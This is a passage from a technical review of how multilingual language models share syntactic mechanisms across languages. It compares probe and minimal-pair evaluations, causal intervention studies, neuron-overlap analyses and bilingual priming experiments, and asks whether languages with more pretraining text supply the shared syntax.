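| Language | In mBERT's pretraining | Error reduction, mBERT probe | Agreement, Gemma 3 27B | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | yes | 53.8% | 99.2% | 2,458 |
| Basque | yes | 33.6% | 96.0% | 273 |
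| Welsh | yes | 29.0% | 90.3% | 1,120 |
| Turkish | yes | 28.6% | 96.9% | 1,742 |
| Armenian | yes | 27.9% | 98.4% | 1,415 |
| Ancient Greek | no | 18.3% | 88.0% | 3,695 |
| K'iche' | no | 10.6% | 65.6% | 131 |
| Ligurian | no | 4.4% | 82.3% | 254 |
| Bhojpuri | no | 3.0% | 85.3% | 34 |
| Skolt Sami | no | −2.6% | 70.3% | 263 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.81, although the models are more than six years apart and one of the tests uses no probe. On both measures, all five languages in mBERT's pretraining data score higher than all five languages that are not in it.

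The four smallest treebanks in the table belong to K'iche', Ligurian, Bhojpuri and Skolt Sami. A lack of trees could fully explain their low probe scores, but it cannot explain why Gemma does badly on them. Small treebanks still yield fewer and less reliable minimal pairs, and Gemma's low scores are not direct evidence of what mBERT had learned.

The two tests agree much less on finer differences. The rank correlation is 0.1 among the five languages in mBERT's pretraining and 0.3 among the other five. Both figures are very uncertain with so few languages, but probes and minimal pairs seem to agree on which languages a model handles badly and not on how to rank the rest. A proper test would run both on the same base model in several dozen languages, with the same number of labelled words for each probe.

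## Whether languages with more text supply the shared syntax

Minimal pairs test whether a model gets agreement right in a language, but not whether it uses the same internal mechanisms as in other languages. If it does, the model could handle a language with little text using syntax it learned mostly from languages with more text. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues looked for this kind of transfer in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They altered a model's internal vectors partway through a sentence and measured how its prediction of the next word changed.

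### Swapping number in Italian and Bulgarian

Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for one direction in the model's vectors that controls a grammatical feature. For verb number, it has five steps:

1. The model reads two Italian phrases, "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" ("the man near the table") and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" ("the men near the table"). It should continue the first with "è" ("is") and the second with "sono" ("are").
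2. The researchers pick a layer and a word position and record the vector there for each phrase. Call the singular one b and the plural one s.
3. They shift b along a direction a until it matches s in that direction, leaving the rest of b unchanged.
4. The model continues from the altered vector. Training adjusts a until "sono" becomes as likely as possible after the singular phrase, while the model itself stays frozen.
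5. The researchers then take a similar pair of Bulgarian phrases and swap their values along the Italian direction. If the model now favours the Bulgarian word for "are" after the singular phrase, the same direction controls number in both languages.

In symbols, the altered vector is

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

where a has length 1 and s·a measures how far s extends along a. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the step. If b = (1, 2), s = (4, 1) and a = (0.6, 0.8), then b·a is 2.2 and s·a is 3.2. The program adds 1.0 times a to b and gets (1.6, 2.8), which matches s along a but otherwise still resembles b.

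Each direction was learned from at most 400 pairs, all of which the model already got right. The limit on labelled examples was the same for every language, so treebank size can't explain the differences between languages.

The strength of a swap is its log odds-ratio, a measure from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*. For a swap from singular to plural, it is

log [ (p(is) / p(are)) before the swap × (p(are) / p(is)) after it ]

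Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "are" 2% before the swap, and 5% and 50% after it. "Is" is then 30 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 10 times as likely as "is" after it. The score is the natural logarithm of the product of these ratios, ln(300), or about 5.7. A swap with no effect scores 0.

Arora and colleagues found that a direction trained with this method could force a model to produce arbitrary outputs, so a high score in the training language proves little. Success in a second language is better evidence because the direction was not trained on that language. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues also added two controls. The first paired the same phrases with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" in place of "is" and "are". The second tested a direction for verb number on a different construction, such as pronoun gender. A direction specific to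 verb number should have little effect in either control.

### Transfer across fifteen languages

The study covers three constructions. No construction includes all fifteen languages, because Chinese verbs, for example, don't change with number.

| Construction | Paired openings | Expected next word | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man / The men near the cabinet" | is / are | 12 |
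| Pronoun gender | "James / Mary lied because" | he / she | 13 |
| Filler-gap | "I know that / what she saw" | the / full stop | 7 |

In the third construction, "what" is the object of "saw", so the sentence can end after the verb. If "that" replaces "what", the verb still needs an object. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap.

The researchers tested four left-to-right models: mGPT and Tiny Aya, which were built to be multilingual, and the versions of Llama 3.2 with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Directions learned in one language worked significantly better in other languages than in either control, for all three constructions, in all four models and at every word position.

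A direction might only link translations of the same few words, such as "is" and "è", without representing number. To check this, the researchers tested the directions on new continuations, such as "has" and "have". Number directions still transferred much better than both controls. Filler-gap directions transferred better than the other-construction control, but at most positions they weren't significantly better than the unrelated-words control. The evidence for a shared filler-gap mechanism is weaker, both for this reason and because it comes from only seven languages.

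In all three constructions, transfer weakened as the grammatical distance between two languages grew. An increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the score by 0.3 to 1.0. If the score uses a natural logarithm, this divides the underlying odds by about 1.4 to 2.8. The effect of belonging to the same language family was less clear. Transfer within a family differed significantly from transfer to all languages in 13 of 36 comparisons, and none of those 13 involved filler-gap sentences.

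Rahbar's steering experiment found no reliable decline with distance when languages, rather than language pairs, were treated as the independent units. The 2026 regression gives each language its own adjustment but assumes that distance has the same effect for all of them, so its result probably looks more certain than it is. Languages with similar grammars also tended to share more word pieces and more words of common origin, and the researchers had too few languages to separate the effects of these similarities. Shared word pieces can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts.

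A larger sample, of 57 languages, supports the role of distance. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the 1% of units (individual numbers in a model's vectors) that differ most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Language pairs with more similar syntax shared more of these units for subject-verb agreement. In English, disabling the units for a construction lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, although the effect varied greatly between models.

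### Pretraining text and hub languages

The idea that languages with more text might supply the shared syntax comes from a study of English. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) compared seven constructions, such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". Directions taken from one construction tended to work better when applied to rarer constructions, and slightly better when they came from more frequent ones. They suggested that common constructions appear often enough for a model to develop a robust mechanism, which it then reuses for similar but rarer ones.

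If languages behaved in the same way, those with more pretraining text would supply mechanisms and those with less would receive them. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested this only in mGPT, the one model of the four with public pretraining data. They treated the languages as a network, with a link from one language to another wherever the first language's direction worked in the second. They measured each language's outgoing and incoming links over a range of thresholds for what counts as working. A hub is a language that scores high on both.

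For the amount of text, they used the number of documents per language in mC4, the web corpus that supplied much of mGPT's training data. These are the correlations:

| Correlation between | Number | Gender | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and outgoing transfer | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Text and incoming transfer | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Outgoing and incoming transfer | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
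| Text and hub score | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Typological centrality and hub score | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Typological centrality measures how similar a language's grammar is, on average, to those of the other languages in the sample. For all three constructions, it predicts which languages are hubs better than the amount of text does. Languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer well. Incoming transfer also lacked the clear negative correlation with amount of text that we would expect if high-text languages supplied syntax and low-text languages received it.

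The researchers conclude that the amount of training data has little effect on sharing, but their results for gender don't fit this. With 13 languages, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, and all three gender correlations with text do. Languages with more text both gave and received more, so text may help increase sharing in both directions rather than make a language mainly a supplier.

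For the other two constructions, the correlations are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The correlation is 0.18 for number agreement (95% interval about −0.4 to 0.7) and 0.36 for filler-gap (about −0.5 to 0.9). The researchers call these correlations suggestive. They also didn't put amount of text and centrality into one regression, so it is unclear how much each explains beyond the other.

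Document counts are a rough proxy too. They don't account for document length, the Wikipedia text that mGPT also trained on, or the mislabelled pages that Chung and colleagues found in mC4. Errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation.

The choice of languages also affects the centrality result. Six of the 12 languages in the number test are Romance (Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and Galician), and the other six are also Indo-European. Spanish is central partly because the sample includes five of its close relatives. In a sample with six Turkic languages, Turkish might be a hub instead of Spanish.

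The correlation between outgoing and incoming transfer may also be somewhat too high. The network in the English study included each construction's effect on itself, which is usually strong and counts toward both scores. If the 2026 network did the same with languages, this would make the two scores more similar, especially in the filler-gap test, which covers only seven languages.

### Shared neurons in 43 languages

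An earlier study of encoders, *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022), reached a different conclusion about the amount of text. It probed mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R for 14 grammatical categories, such as number, gender and case. For each language and category, it identified the 50 neurons (positions in the vector) that best predicted the category, then counted how many each pair of languages shared.

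On average, about 10 of the 50 neurons (20%) overlapped. In mBERT, which has 768 neurons per vector, two random sets of 50 would share about three. For grammatical number, the overlap was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs in mBERT and 51% in the base version of XLM-R. For case, the figures were 10% and 18%.

Stańczak and colleagues found that related languages shared more neurons. Languages with more pretraining text also shared more neurons with the others on average. The paper calls this correlation very high but shows it only in a chart. It suggests that more text gives a language better representations, which are more entangled with those of other languages.

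Differences in the amount of labelled data could also affect the measured overlap. Stańczak and colleagues used whatever each treebank provided, after removing rare words, and don't report equalising the amounts. A probe trained on few examples identifies the important neurons less reliably. If two languages used the same 50 neurons, but a small treebank led the probe to find only half of them in one language, the measured overlap would fall to about half. Languages with more raw text tend to have larger treebanks, so this effect alone could make overlap rise with pretraining text.

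About three quarters of the languages are Indo-European, so a European language with plenty of pretraining text has many relatives in the sample. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the neurons the probe picks out, whereas a swap can.

de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, avoided the problem of unequal labels by using the same number of test sentences in English, German, French, Russian and Hebrew. They looked for the 100 neurons per language that best distinguished correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement. When the subject and verb were far apart, ten neurons were among the top 100 in all five languages in XLM-R, compared with four in mBERT. By chance, one would expect 0.03.

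XLM-R had far more pretraining text than mBERT, which fits the idea that more text leads to more sharing, though the two models also differ in vocabulary and training method. Because this comparison only involves total text, it doesn't show that the languages with the most text supply syntax to the others. Hebrew overlapped least with the other languages, and de Varda and Marelli suggest this may be because its family and word structure are different.

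### Bilingual models with equal amounts of text

Controlling the training text directly avoids many of these problems. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, trained 16 small left-to-right models, each on English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Each model started with either language of its pair and, halfway through training, switched to the second language alone or to an equal mix of both. The amounts of text were the same for all four pairs, so a difference between Dutch and Greek couldn't come from having more Dutch text.

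The measure of shared syntax was structural priming, the tendency to repeat a recent sentence structure. The active "The taxi chases the truck" and the passive "The truck is chased by the taxi" describe the same event. If a Spanish passive raises the model's probability for the English passive relative to the active, the model probably represents passives similarly in both languages.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found weaker priming in Polish and Greek, and they suspected the cause was that those languages had less training text. The differences remained when the amount of text was equal. When the second language replaced the first during training, priming survived to the end in all the Dutch and Spanish models, but mostly disappeared in the Polish and Greek ones. Priming into English was also more consistent than priming from English. In models that kept both languages,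 all five sets of test sentences showed significant priming from the other language into English, but only two did from English into the other language.

Arnett and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Polish and Greek to their greater differences from English. But priming from English was significant into Greek and not into Spanish, which doesn't entirely fit that explanation. The Dutch tests also used constructions, such as "shows the boxer a hat", that the tests in the other three languages did not, so the Dutch results may differ because of the construction rather than the language. Stray English in the other languages' text could have strengthened priming into English. Still, this is the best evidence that languages can share syntax unequally even when they have equal amounts of text.

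Sharing also began early. In the model trained first on English and then on English and Dutch together, stable priming appeared within 600 steps of the first Dutch text, after 4.9 million Dutch tokens. In the models that kept both languages, stable priming emerged at about the same time as scores on a grammar test jumped. A language may therefore need some text before it can share a structure with another, but much less than the billions of tokens available for the languages with the most text.

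### A mostly English model and a multilingual one

If balanced training text encouraged sharing, a multilingual model should share more syntax across languages than one trained mostly on English. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

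They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. For each language, they trained a probe to recognise a concept such as plural number or past tense, and identified the 32 features that most influenced its output. Up to half of these features were shared across languages, and the overlap was similar in both models. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

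Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%. In a translation test with English, French, German and Turkish, changing a single feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the output, though some changes failed or produced nonsense.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model trained on enough text may not need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared grammatical features. A small share of a very large corpus can still contain a great deal of French or German, so the comparison is weak evidence about languages with hardly any text. The method may also be biased towards shared features, because the autoencoders were trained on mostly English text and could have missed features that rarely appear in it. Another weakness, noted by Boguraev,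 Nakai and colleagues, is that retraining such autoencoders can produce different features.

The shared features, like the overlapping subspaces that Chi and colleagues found with structural probes, show that a model uses the same representation for several languages. They don't show which language's text the model learned it from, so they don't show that English supplied it, either.

### Learning syntax and sharing it

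How well a model learns a language's syntax is a separate question from how far it uses the same mechanism for other languages. A model could handle Japanese agreement with pronouns perfectly through a mechanism it uses for no other language. It could also process Northern Sami with a mechanism it uses for Finnish and still make many mistakes, because it doesn't recognise the words the mechanism works on.

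The amount of text affects learning, as Chau and colleagues' Maltese parser and the EuroLLM comparison showed. Neither result depends on whether the languages share a mechanism.

The swap experiment, by contrast, largely removes differences in how well the models learned each language before it measures sharing. The researchers trained only on sentence pairs that the model got right, and the models scored at least 90% on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. Most of the fifteen languages also have plenty of text. The amount of text could therefore have little effect on sharing among them and still determine whether a model learns Wolof or Skolt Sami at all.

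The results don't completely separate the two questions, however. The transfer scores appear to be raw odds, not adjusted for how well a direction works in its own language. A language in which the model predicts pronouns very confidently could score high on transfer both to and from other languages just because the model has learned it well. This might explain part of the strong link between text and transfer for gender. Dividing each score by the effect within the language, as the researchers did in their first experiment, would show how much of the link remains.

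A model may also need to learn a language's syntax before it can share it with other languages. Blevins and colleagues found that probes could recover syntax within each language long before they transferred well between languages. In Arnett and colleagues' models, these two stages came closer together, perhaps because the model had already learned its first language when the second was introduced.

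Testing whether languages with more text supply the shared syntax requires models that differ only in their mix of text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained suitable models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20%, divided the rest equally among the other four languages, and built the vocabulary from equal amounts of all five. Repeating the swaps in these models would show whether an English direction works better in German or Arabic when English makes up more of the text. If it works equally well at 20% and 90%, English's role in the shared mechanism isn't due to its share of the text.
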